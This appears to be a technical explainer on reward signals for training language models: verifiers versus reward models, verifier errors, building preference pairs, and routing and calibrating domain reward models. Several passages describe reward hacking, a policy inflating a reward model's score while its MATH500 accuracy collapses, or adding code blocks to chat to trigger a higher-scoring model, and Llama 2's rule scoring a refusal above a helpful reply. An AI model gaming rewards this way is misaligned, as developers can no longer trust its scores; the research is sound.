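A verifier is a program that checks whether a response is correct, usually by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running code against tests. If a verifier can score the policy's math and code responses, a developer could leave math and code pairs out of the reward model's mixture and give their share to chat and safety, where questions such as whether a refusal was warranted take judgment. Whether that is wise depends on how many of the policy's prompts have a reliable verifier and on what else the reward model has to do.

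### Training on a verifier's result

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the usual objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model's score with the verifier's result. Lambert and colleagues introduced the method under that name as the last training stage of Tulu 3, where they used PPO with the reward

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

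Tülu 3 used a reward of 10 for each response that passed verification. The team chose this value after pilot experiments and didn't tune it further. The 29,946 training prompts consisted of 7,473 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check. For the math problems, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. The team left verification by code execution to later work.

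In the largest Tulu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, preference training (DPO) and RLVR improved different skills. DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised MATH to 67.3 and AlpacaEval 2 slightly, to 51.4.

### Evidence for leaving the pairs out

In Tulu 3, Lambert and colleagues added math and code counterparts of Persona IF to the fine-tuning prompts they reused for DPO. Neither improved the tests it targeted, and both slightly lowered the average score.

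These DPO results are weak evidence about reward models, because a pair could help a reward model recognize a wrong step without helping a policy avoid one. Other math pairs have also worked with DPO in the Tulu 2.5 experiments, where PRM800k raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points.

In a second Tulu 3 experiment, Lambert and colleagues ran PPO on GSM8K at six strengths of the KL penalty, either with the verifier's reward alone or with a reward model's score added to it. The verifier's reward alone did better. The added scores seemed to introduce noise, especially in the average across all evaluations.

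That experiment covers one task, with short numeric answers that are easy to check. The reward model appears to be the team's general, untuned one, trained on UltraFeedback. The way the two scores were combined was also crude. When two responses are both correct, each gets 10 from the verifier, so only the reward model's score separates them, and the policy learns to produce whatever that model scores higher.

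Code offers a broader comparison. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained two Qwen3 base models by reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. They varied only the source of the reward. These are the average scores on four coding benchmarks:

| Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Passing all tests (RLVR) | 37.0 | 39.1 |
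| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, a code reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler, a code reward model | 38.6 | 43.4 |

The general reward model and the older code model were both poor substitutes for tests. CodeScaler did better than the tests, even though it was trained on pairs that those same tests had labelled. It also outperformed RLVR by 0.6 to 2.2 points on two sets of synthetic problems. It had an advantage in those runs because it had been trained on the verified problems, while the RLVR policies had only the weaker synthetic tests.

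Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to CodeScaler's graded scores, which distinguish between programs that a pass-or-fail reward treats alike. Graded scores alone may not be enough. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter policy for the fraction of tests it passed. The policy learned faster at first than with a pass-or-fail reward, but its final performance was about the same.

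### Correct answers that verifiers reject

Rule-based math verifiers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) checked one response to each of 500 MATH problems and found 52 wrongful rejections and no wrongful acceptances. In one case, the verifier rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. A language model judge made more errors of both kinds, with 81 wrongful rejections and 168 wrongful acceptances.

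Automatic checkers can also reject a correct answer because its units differ from those in the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference, and finds that such rejections make reinforcement learning less efficient.

Rule-based verifiers reject correct answers more often outside math. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that they accept 86% to 93% of correct math answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. The reference answers can also be wrong. In a sample of database-query problems, 62% had annotation errors.

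Wrongful rejections become a larger share of all rejections as the policy improves. Suppose the policy answers a share $p$ of problems correctly, and the verifier accepts a share $\rho$ of correct answers and no wrong ones. The share of rejected responses that are in fact correct is then

$$\frac{p(1-\rho)}{1-p\rho}$$

If a checker accepts a fraction $\rho = 0.9$ of correct answers and rejects every wrong one, the share of rejected responses that are actually correct is 9% for a policy that gets half the problems right, 29% for one that gets 80% right, and 66% for one that gets 95% right. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

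Verifier errors also affect preference pairs. If a pair contrasts an accepted answer with one that the verifier wrongly rejected, both answers are correct, and the label only reflects which one matches the reference's notation. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer, for example, fractions to decimals.

A reward model doesn't need matching notation, so it can accept some correct answers that rules reject. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared a reward model with rules on 750 responses to math problems whose answers are hard to check. They counted a response as accepted by the reward model if its score reached a cutoff.

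| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based verifier | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based verifier | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff of 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff of 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

With the low cutoff, the reward model accepted most of the correct answers but nearly half of the wrong ones too. With the high cutoff, it accepted fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the best rules did. It is therefore a poor replacement for a verifier when the developer needs a yes-or-no decision. The choice of rules mattered as much as the choice between rules and a reward model.

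### Prompts and uses that have no verifier

Users rarely supply a reference answer or test suite with their questions, but a developer can sometimes generate tests for code. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 124,006 programming questions and generate about 20 tests for each. A stronger coding model then attempted every question, and they deleted the tests that its solution failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

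Generated tests can work well as a reward. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used tests written by a 4B model to train a 14B policy, and the improvements were comparable to those from ground-truth labels. Zhu and colleagues had less success with synthetic problems. Their 8B policy averaged 33.5 after RLVR on one synthetic set, compared with 37.0 after RLVR on the verified problems, though the two sets differed in their problems as well as their tests.

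With a reward model, the developer can also train on problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 such problems to their 24,000 verified ones and used CodeScaler for the reward. They report an average score of 39.6, which is 14.6 points above the base model but only 1 point above the 38.6 reached without the new problems. They also tried the other two reward models on the larger set. With Skywork-Reward-V2, training collapsed as responses became extremely long, and with AceCodeRM the policy steadily got worse.

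Best-of-N selection usually happens after deployment, when there is no reference to check answers against. Zeng and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on coding benchmarks from 40.9 with a single answer to 49.3 by using their 7-billion-parameter reward model to choose from 64 answers. A perfect selector would have reached 72.3. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeScaler selected about as well as a method that writes and runs new tests, and took 0.31 seconds per problem instead of 3.20.

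Developers also use reward models to label or filter training data, but general reward models have been weak at judging code. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), the source of the PPE Correctness scores in the Skywork comparison, tested whether reward models could pick out correct responses to prompts with checkable answers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. ArmoRM scored 71% on MATH but only 54% on MBPP Plus, a set of Python problems, and the first 8B Skywork model scored 70% and 52%. ArmoRM had labelled the Magpie code pairs in Skywork's training data, so many of those labels were probably wrong. Running tests on the same programs would have produced better labels.

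A reward model's accuracy on math may also matter for the policy's general quality. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose DPO training pairs for the same base model, then had people compare the resulting policies. Among the domains with checkable answers, accuracy on MATH best predicted the human ratings. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings better than accuracy on correctness did.

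Tulu 3 gives one more reason to keep a reward model, even when a verifier supplies all the rewards. PPO needs a value model, which estimates partway through a response how much reward the response will earn. Lambert and colleagues got their best GSM8K results, and higher average scores, when they started the value model from a general reward model instead of from the DPO policy. Starting from a reward model doesn't require math pairs, since they had trained theirs on UltraFeedback. This reason matters less for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that has no value model. Tao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used GRPO.

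### Combining the verifier with a reward model

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a clear solution and a muddled one that reaches the right number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hybrid that runs the tests first and then uses a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. The difficulty is adding the judge's score without letting it outweigh correctness.

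The method that Tao and colleagues developed, HERO, confines the reward model's scores to narrow bands. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. HERO first divides the responses into those the verifier accepted and those it rejected. Let $u$ be a response's position within its group, from 0 for the lowest reward model score to 1 for the highest. The reward is

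$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if accepted} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the accepted responses have reward model scores of 2 and 5, and the rejected ones have scores of 1 and 6. The accepted responses get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones get −0.05 and 0.05. The rejected response with the highest reward model score therefore gets a much lower reward than either accepted response. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

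The bands also help when the verifier gives every response to a prompt the same result. With a verifier alone, the rewards would all be equal and GRPO would provide no training signal for that prompt, but HERO still ranks the responses.

Tao and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on problems that were either easy or hard to verify, then tested it on both kinds:

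| Reward | Easy training, easy tests | Easy training, hard tests | Hard training, easy tests | Hard training, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

Training with the verifier alone beat training with the reward model when the training problems were easy to check. When they were hard to check, the policy trained with the verifier alone scored slightly lower on the easy-to-check tests than it had before training. Some of those problems may have been difficult to solve rather than hard to check, since Tao and colleagues selected problems where a sampled solution had failed the verifier. HERO had the best average in all four comparisons, but its largest gain may be specific to the Qwen model. On one of the two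 hard-to-check tests, after training on easy-to-check problems, that model scored 73.2 with HERO and 61.0 with the verifier alone. A second base model scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with the verifier alone on the same test.

A plain weighted sum of the two rewards did little or no better than the verifier alone. At three different weights, it scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy tests, compared with 58.3 for the verifier and 62.0 for HERO. This agrees with the GSM8K result from Tulu 3 and suggests that the way the rewards were combined was at least part of the problem there.

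Grading the rejected responses helped more than grading the accepted ones, perhaps because the rejected group contains correct answers that the verifier missed. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times as large made little difference.

The verifier also limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. With easily verified problems, accuracy stayed near 80%.

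Even a simple check can help. Zhu and colleagues parsed each program before scoring it, gave a reward of zero if the syntax was invalid, and transformed the reward model's scores so that every valid program scored above zero. With Skywork-Reward-V2, these two changes raised the policy's score on the CodeContests benchmark from 23.2 to 27.5.

### How verified pairs affect other domains

Training on verified pairs from one domain can improve a reward model in another. CodeScaler was trained only on code pairs, but on RM-Bench it scored higher than the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model on math (79.9 to 75.0) and chat (83.0 to 80.6) as well as code (76.9 to 73.6). Its safety score, 96.4, was almost the same as Skywork's. Code pairs could hardly account for a safety score that high, so the model it started from must have contributed a good deal.

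The math-only training in *RM-OPD* transferred in the other direction, improving accuracy on code. It also lowered the Safety score, so a developer who adds verified pairs should watch the scores in other categories.

### Building pairs from a verifier

The basic recipe is to sample several responses to each problem, run the verifier, and pair a correct response with an incorrect one. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ samples include at least one of each is

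$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance that 16 samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer is nearly 100% at $p = 0.5$, 56% at $p = 0.95$ and 28% at $p = 0.02$. Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most likely to yield a pair. They also produce fewer mislabelled rejected answers than easy problems do. Zeng and colleagues took 16 samples per question and got usable pairs from 46,618 questions, just over half of their filtered set.

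The samples should come from the policy or from models like it, so that they contain the errors the reward model will have to recognize. Zeng and colleagues sampled from the model they built their reward model on. Zhu and colleagues reused the responses a policy had produced during RLVR, from early failures to later successes. They also added solutions to other problems as incorrect responses, so the reward model would have to consider the question as well as the code.

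For code, the developer has to decide how to treat programs that pass only some tests. Zeng and colleagues required the preferred program to pass more than 80% of tests and to lead the other by more than 40 percentage points. They excluded programs that passed no tests, because many of these had failed over a small syntax error or a missing package. Zhu and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. When they lowered the threshold to 70%, the average benchmark score after reinforcement learning fell from 38.6 to 37.9. The whole drop came from the easiest benchmark, MBPP, while scores on the two contest benchmarks rose. The strict rule is a reasonable default, but this experiment doesn't settle which rule is better.

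The choice of tests had a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on pairs labelled by synthetic tests and used each reward model to train a policy on the same problems. The policy trained with the synthetic-test model scored 11.6 on CodeForces, and the policy trained with the verified-test model scored 16.0.

For math, it is worth checking the rejected responses with a second verifier that tests for numerical equality and converts units, then discarding any response that either verifier accepts. It also helps to inspect problems on which the verifier rejects nearly everything, because *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifier errors cluster within problems, so one awkwardly written reference answer can spoil many pairs.

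#### Matching length and style

Correct and incorrect responses can differ in ways unrelated to correctness. One baseline that Frick and colleagues tested judges responses purely by verbosity. It was right 50% of the time on MATH but only 31% on MBPP Plus, which implies that the shorter code responses were usually correct. A reward model trained on code pairs not matched for length could learn to prefer short responses and carry that preference into chat.

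Suppose 10 of 16 sampled responses to a problem are correct, which gives 60 possible correct-incorrect pairs. The developer can keep one or two in which the responses have similar lengths and the same format, such as a code block followed by an explanation. Across the dataset, the correct response should be longer in about half the pairs. To check this, the developer can train a simple classifier on only length and formatting. If it predicts the labels much better than chance on new problems, the reward model could still use those features as a shortcut.

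Keeping only one or two pairs per problem prevents problems with many correct and incorrect answers from dominating the source. Any held-out set should contain problems that aren't in the training set, not just different pairs, or the reward model could do well by remembering answers.

Closely matched responses tend to produce small gradients, so the developer may need to give a source that contains them a larger share of the mixture or use a correction such as NormBT.

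To teach a reward model which of two correct solutions is better explained, the developer needs pairs in which both responses pass the verifier and a person or a language model compares the explanations. Correctness labels can't teach this because they are the same for both responses. These pairs are especially useful for a method like HERO, where the reward model ranks responses only within the groups defined by the verifier.

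### Choosing a signal for each type of prompt

The right share for math and code pairs depends on which prompts the reward model will score. Suppose math makes up 30% of the policy's prompts and a verifier alone handles 80% of those. Of every 100 prompts, the reward model then scores 76, and 6 of them, or about 8%, are math. If the reward model has no other use, a math share close to 8% is a more sensible starting point than 30%. A developer who also plans to use it for best-of-N or data filtering should set the share higher.

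| Type of prompt | Signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Math with a short numeric answer | Verifier only | Rules make few errors here, and adding general reward model scores hurt on GSM8K |
| Math with a set, formula or phrase as its answer | Both, with the reward model confined to bands | Rules reject many correct answers |
| Science questions with a reference answer | Both, after measuring how often the rules reject correct answers | Rules may miss half the correct answers |
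| Proofs and other math with no reference | Reward model only, while tracking accuracy on problems that have answers | The policy can learn to exploit the reward model |
| Code with thorough tests | Verifier only, unless a reward model trained on test-labelled pairs beats it in a trial | General reward models did much worse than tests |
| Code with a clear specification but no tests | Verifier only, using generated and filtered tests | Generated tests can come close to ground-truth labels |
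| Code requests too vague to test | Reward model only, after a syntax check | No program can decide whether the response is right |
| Tutoring, or code that others must read | Both, with the reward model ranking correct responses | The verifier ignores the explanation |
| Best-of-N on new questions | Reward model only, or generated tests if delay is acceptable | No reference is available at that point |

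## One mixed reward model or several domain models with a router

A pipeline that sends checkable prompts to a verifier and the rest to a reward model already contains a simple router. A developer can extend this by training a separate reward model for each domain, so that chat pairs and code pairs no longer compete for the same parameters. The router then has to choose the right model for each prompt, and the models' scores may be on different scales. Other designs fall between one mixed model and several separate ones.

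| Design | Training | Scoring a response |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed model | All pairs train one set of parameters | One pass through the model |
| Hard router | Each domain's pairs train their own model, and a classifier learns to recognize the domain | The classifier selects one model, which supplies the score |
| Gated heads | All data share a backbone, with several output layers (heads) and a small network (the gate) that weights them | One pass gives all the heads' scores, and the gate blends them |
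| Merged model | Domain models start from the same parameters, and the developer averages them after training | One pass through the merged model |

### Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness

Meta combined its two Llama 2 reward models with a fixed rule. Let $R_s$ be the safety model's score for a response and $R_h$ the helpfulness model's score, both between 0 and 1. The combined score is

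$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged prompts that might draw an unsafe response. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the cutoff were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it.

In Meta's over-refusal example, the rule scores the refusal above the comedy roast, even though the roast had the higher helpfulness score. The roast had a safety score of 0.05, so that is its combined score. The refusal had a safety score of 0.93, so if the prompt has no tag, its combined score is its helpfulness score, 0.38.

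The rule also makes the reward jump at the cutoff. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. Meta then inverted the sigmoid, which turns those two rewards into −1.8 and 2.2, and standardized the results to keep PPO stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

Meta argued for separate helpfulness and safety reward models because a single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as choose the better response. Meta did not report building one model for both tasks. But its helpfulness model came close to the safety model's average accuracy on Meta's safety test, so using it everywhere would have reduced accuracy only slightly, except on pairs where one response was clearly safer.

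### Separate models with a hard router

Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, made a direct comparison. They treated five public datasets as domains, trained a 185-million-parameter model on each, and trained a sixth model of the same size to route prompts. The alternative was one 185-million-parameter model trained on all 140,841 pairs. These are the average accuracies over five seeds:

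| Dataset | Share of training pairs | One mixed model | Five models and a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | 57.0% | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 14.2% | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| SHP | 13.8% | 62.3 | 64.2 |
| Dahoas | 10.6% | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Oasst | 4.4% | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Average | | 69.5 | 70.0 |

Namgoong and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as statistically similar, and every difference in the table is below that threshold. Two of the datasets had little room to show a benefit, since both designs scored near chance on HellaSwag and nearly perfectly on Dahoas. On the other three, routing raised the average by 1.0 point. A larger single mixed model, with 435 million parameters, averaged 69.7, which is about half the overall gain from routing with 40% of the routed system's parameters.

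The case for specialists looks stronger in *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), which used mostly Chinese conversations and a 1.8-billion-parameter base model. Reward models trained only on roleplay, chitchat or text creation reached accuracies of 56.7%, 54.3% and 58.1% on their own domains. A model trained on all three reached 52.0%, 51.5% and 54.8%, even though its training data included all of the specialists' data. All these accuracies are close to guessing, so they may be weak evidence about a stronger base model that learns each domain well.

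The full DMoERM system beat other methods by 6 to 8 points, but only part of that gain came from routing between domains. Within each domain, Quan also trained small add-on modules for separate aspects of quality, such as empathy in roleplay, and a network to combine them. These raised roleplay accuracy from 56% to 68%. A version with the aspect modules but no domain router came second overall, and Quan recommends it when memory or domain data is limited.

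A router can also choose among reward models that other people have trained. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, started with four small public models and recorded which of them ranked each of 50,402 labelled pairs correctly. They trained a 135-million-parameter router to predict, from the prompt and both responses, which model to trust. They tested it on pairs that at least one of the four had ranked correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%:

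| Method | HelpSteer3 test pairs | RewardBench 2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| Random choice | 79.8 | 84.5 |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Trained router | 90.3 | 87.9 |

The router beat the best single model by 8.9 points on pairs like its training data and by 0.3 points on RewardBench 2. On that benchmark's math questions, the router scored 86.8, while one of the four models scored 90.1. Sending all math questions to that model would have worked better, but a developer would have to test each model on similar math to identify it in advance.

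To handle new prompts, Wu and Lu kept updating the router while they trained a policy with DPO. For each response pair, the router samples a plausible estimate of each reward model's value and picks the model with the highest one, so models whose value is uncertain still get some trials. The resulting policy scored 63.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 75.7 on GSM8K. The best single reward model on each test led to scores of 61.9 and 74.5, and random routing led to 58.4 and 73.5. Choosing well among existing models helped in these tests, but they didn't include a mixed reward model trained on the four models' combined data.

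### One backbone with several heads and a gate

ArmoRM, the model that labelled Skywork's Magpie pairs, has one backbone and 19 heads. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it in two stages. They took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B, froze it, and fitted the heads to ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Then they froze the heads and trained a gate on preference pairs. If $r_k$ is the score from head $k$ and $g_k$ the gate's weight for it, the reward is

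$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k'(x,y), \qquad r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. They depend only on the prompt, so the gate applies the same weights to every response to that prompt. The correction $\lambda_k$ removes each head's correlation with verbosity, because most of the ratings favoured long answers.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Headline score |
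|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bradley–Terry model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM with the gate | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

The two rows differ in more than the gate. ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings and further preference pairs, and the verbosity correction may account for some of the gain on Chat Hard. Training a plain model on the same extra data would separate these effects. The Reasoning score should also be read with caution, since Frick and colleagues later found that ArmoRM performed close to chance on Python problems.

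Freezing the heads before training the combination may lose accuracy. Wen and colleagues also tried this two-stage approach on helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. It matched the weighted preference on 85.5% of pairs, better than their single-output model but 10.8 points below training everything together. They attribute the shortfall to errors in the frozen heads, which the second stage can't correct.

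#### MiCRo routes among preferences, not domains

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use a gate for another purpose. Their heads stand for groups of annotators who want different things, such as brevity or scientific rigour, and the groups aren't labelled in the data. The model has to infer them from ordinary preference pairs. For a prompt $x$, it predicts

$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \sum_k f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,w) - r_k(x,l)\big)$$

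where $f_k(x)$ is the weight of group $k$. A second stage adjusts these weights with 50 examples per attribute in which the prompt states what the user wants.

On HelpSteer2, MiCRo averaged 78.3% across five attributes, and a single head on the same 3-billion-parameter backbone averaged 76.3%. On RPR, a dataset in which each user states a criterion, MiCRo averaged 82.2% and the single head 65.9%. The training sets exaggerate the need for several heads because the researchers removed pairs on which all the attributes agreed. When both models were trained on Preference 700K and tested on RPR, which was new to them, MiCRo led by only 81.1% to 80.0%.

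MiCRo addresses conflicts like the one in the length example, where the prompt alone doesn't determine which preference applies, so it doesn't show that code and chat need separate heads. A domain router can't resolve that conflict if both groups of annotators labelled chat data.

### Merging the parameters

Averaging the parameters of domain models removes the router. With two models, the merged parameters are

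$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{general}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}}$$

and the developer chooses $\lambda$ on held-out pairs from both domains. The models need the same architecture and usually a common starting point, or corresponding parameters may do different jobs.

*DogeRM* (2024) merges a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned on math or code. It does this because experts have to label domain preference pairs, whereas example solutions and fine-tuned models are easy to find. The final score layer has to come from the reward model, since the language model has none. Merging adds knowledge about the domain but no information about which of two answers people prefer.

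*UMM-RM* (2025) begins with one reward model, expands it into several experts, and merges them back into an ordinary model after training. It uses preference pairs to calibrate the merge. The aim is to leave fewer weaknesses for PPO to exploit without making the reward model slower to run.

A merged model can't weight the domain models differently for each prompt, as a router can. If a math model and a safety model share a frozen backbone and differ only in their final linear layers, averaging those layers gives exactly the average of their scores. The safety model then gets equal weight on math questions, and the model whose scores have the larger scale has more influence. When deeper layers are also merged, the result no longer exactly matches the average of the scores, and it may perform better or worse. The relevant baseline for the merge is one mixed model trained on the same pairs.

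### Why the scores don't line up

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that reward models rank responses to a fixed prompt. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so a code reward model might score typical answers around 8 and a chat reward model around −2, even if the answers are equally good.

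The score gap between good and bad answers also varies between domain models. Label noise shrinks it, and longer training can widen it as the model grows more confident about pairs it has memorized. A code model trained on test results may therefore score good answers 5 points above bad ones, while a chat model trained on noisy votes separates them by less than 1 point.

None of this matters for best-of-N if one model scores all N responses, or for labelling DPO pairs if the same model scores both responses in a pair, as in Wu and Lu's system. They designed it for DPO and didn't test it with PPO, which uses the scores themselves.

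With PPO, one policy learns from all the domains together. In theory, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding 10 to every response's score for a prompt does not change the policy here, but multiplying the scores does. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 0.5 between two chat responses makes the policy favour the higher-scoring one by an extra factor of $e^1$, or 2.7, while a gap of 2 between two code responses gives a factor of $e^4$, or 55. The policy therefore moves much further from its starting point on code, as though code had a KL penalty a quarter as strong.

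Offsets can still disrupt training in practice. PPO reinforces responses that score above its value model's estimate, and early estimates may not reflect the difference in scores between domains. PPO could then strongly reinforce mediocre code answers because the code reward model's scores are high.

If routing depends on the response, the policy can also influence which model scores it. For example, if code blocks trigger a code model that gives higher scores, the policy can raise its reward by adding code to chat answers. Routing on the prompt alone prevents this. Llama 2's rule also depends on the response, but the policy seldom gains by triggering it because a low safety score usually replaces a higher reward.

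### What calibration does

A developer can remove offsets by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and subtracting their average score. Subtracting the score of a single reference response takes less compute but is noisier. *Expected Reward Prediction* shows how to predict the average reward a language model would earn on a prompt before it generates a response. This prediction could serve as the baseline without extra samples. Quan shifted each reward model's scores to an average of zero after training, which aligns the models overall but leaves differences between prompts.

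A developer can set the scale by fitting one multiplier for each domain on held-out pairs. The multiplier $a_d$ minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(a_d\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap in favour of the labelled winner. Suppose a math model always scores the two responses 4 points apart and is right 88% of the time. The log-odds of 88% are 2.0, so the multiplier is 0.5. A chat model that always scores them 0.5 points apart and is right 70% of the time needs a multiplier of 1.7, which brings its gaps to 0.85.

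Math still has larger gaps after this correction because the math model is more reliable. Dividing each domain's scores by their standard deviation would make the typical gaps equal, so a domain with nearly random labels would influence the policy as much as one with clean labels. Standard GRPO similarly normalizes the rewards for each prompt by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes offsets and scales, but it can turn tiny score differences between equally good responses into rewards as large as those for real differences in quality.

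Meta standardized the reward after its rule had chosen between the safety and helpfulness models. This controlled the overall size of the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it couldn't correct a difference in scale between the two models. A developer who wants their scores on the same scale has to calibrate each model before combining them.

MiCRo limits the effect of scale by averaging the heads' probabilities. Suppose two equally weighted heads give score gaps of 3 and −0.5 between two responses. The average probability is 0.67, and it rises only to 0.69 if the first head's scores become ten times as large. With averaged scores, the same change would raise the predicted probability from 0.78 to almost 1. PPO needs a score for a single response, so a developer using MiCRo's probabilities has to compare each response with a reference response.

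A positive multiplier never changes which of two responses a model prefers, so calibration can't repair a poor ranking. Calibration also has to be repeated as the policy changes, because the policy's responses drift away from those used to fit the calibration. One mixed model reduces these problems by passing all prompts through the same parameters, but it doesn't remove them, because the loss still doesn't determine each prompt's reward offset and some domains have noisier labels.

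### How accurate the router has to be

Suppose specialists score 85% in their own domains and 60% outside them, while a mixed model scores 82% everywhere. If the router picks the right specialist with probability $p$, the routed system's accuracy is $85p + 60(1-p)$. It beats the mixed model only if

$$p > \frac{82-60}{85-60} = 0.88$$

A router that is right 95% of the time gives 83.75%, a gain of 1.75 points. A perfect one gives 3 points. The requirement changes quickly with the other numbers, here with specialists fixed at 85% in their own domains:

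| Mixed model | Specialist outside its domain | Router accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 82% | 60% | 88% |
| 84% | 60% | 96% |
| 82% | 75% | 70% |

The threshold is much lower for Quan's three domains. The specialists averaged 56.4% in their own domains and 50.9% in the others, while the mixed model averaged 52.8%. If the router's errors are split evenly between the two wrong specialists, it needs to choose the right one only 34% of the time to match the mixed model, which is barely better than picking one of the three at random. Routing is easy to justify when specialists clearly beat the mixed model in their own domains and do only slightly worse than it in the others.

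Prompts that span two domains raise the accuracy a router needs to match the mixed model. A request for code that scans a network involves both code and safety, and neither specialist has learned the whole task. Suppose 10% of prompts span two domains, and any specialist scores 72% on them while the mixed model still scores 82%. The router then has to be right on 92% of the remaining prompts. If 20% of prompts span two domains, it has to be right on 98% of the rest, and above 23%, the specialists score below the mixed model even with perfect routing.

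#### Keeping the mixed model as a fallback

A developer can avoid many routing errors by sending prompts to the mixed model when the router is uncertain. Suppose the router is right 97% of the time on the 80% of prompts where it is confident, and 60% of the time on the rest. Routing every prompt to a domain model gives 82.4% accuracy, hardly better than the mixed model. Sending the uncertain 20% to the mixed model instead gives 83.8%.

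This works only if the router's confidence matches its accuracy, so the developer should check that match on prompts from policy training. Testing on familiar data can be badly misleading, since the 8.9-point advantage in Wu and Lu's results fell to 0.3 points on unfamiliar data. The same fallback can serve domains where the specialist doesn't beat the mixed model.

### Memory, speed and small domains

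Five reward models with 8 billion parameters each take about 80 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 GB for one. PPO already needs memory for the policy, its reference copy and the value model. A hard router runs only one specialist per response, so computation grows much less than memory. Majority voting or blending separate models requires running all of them on each response.

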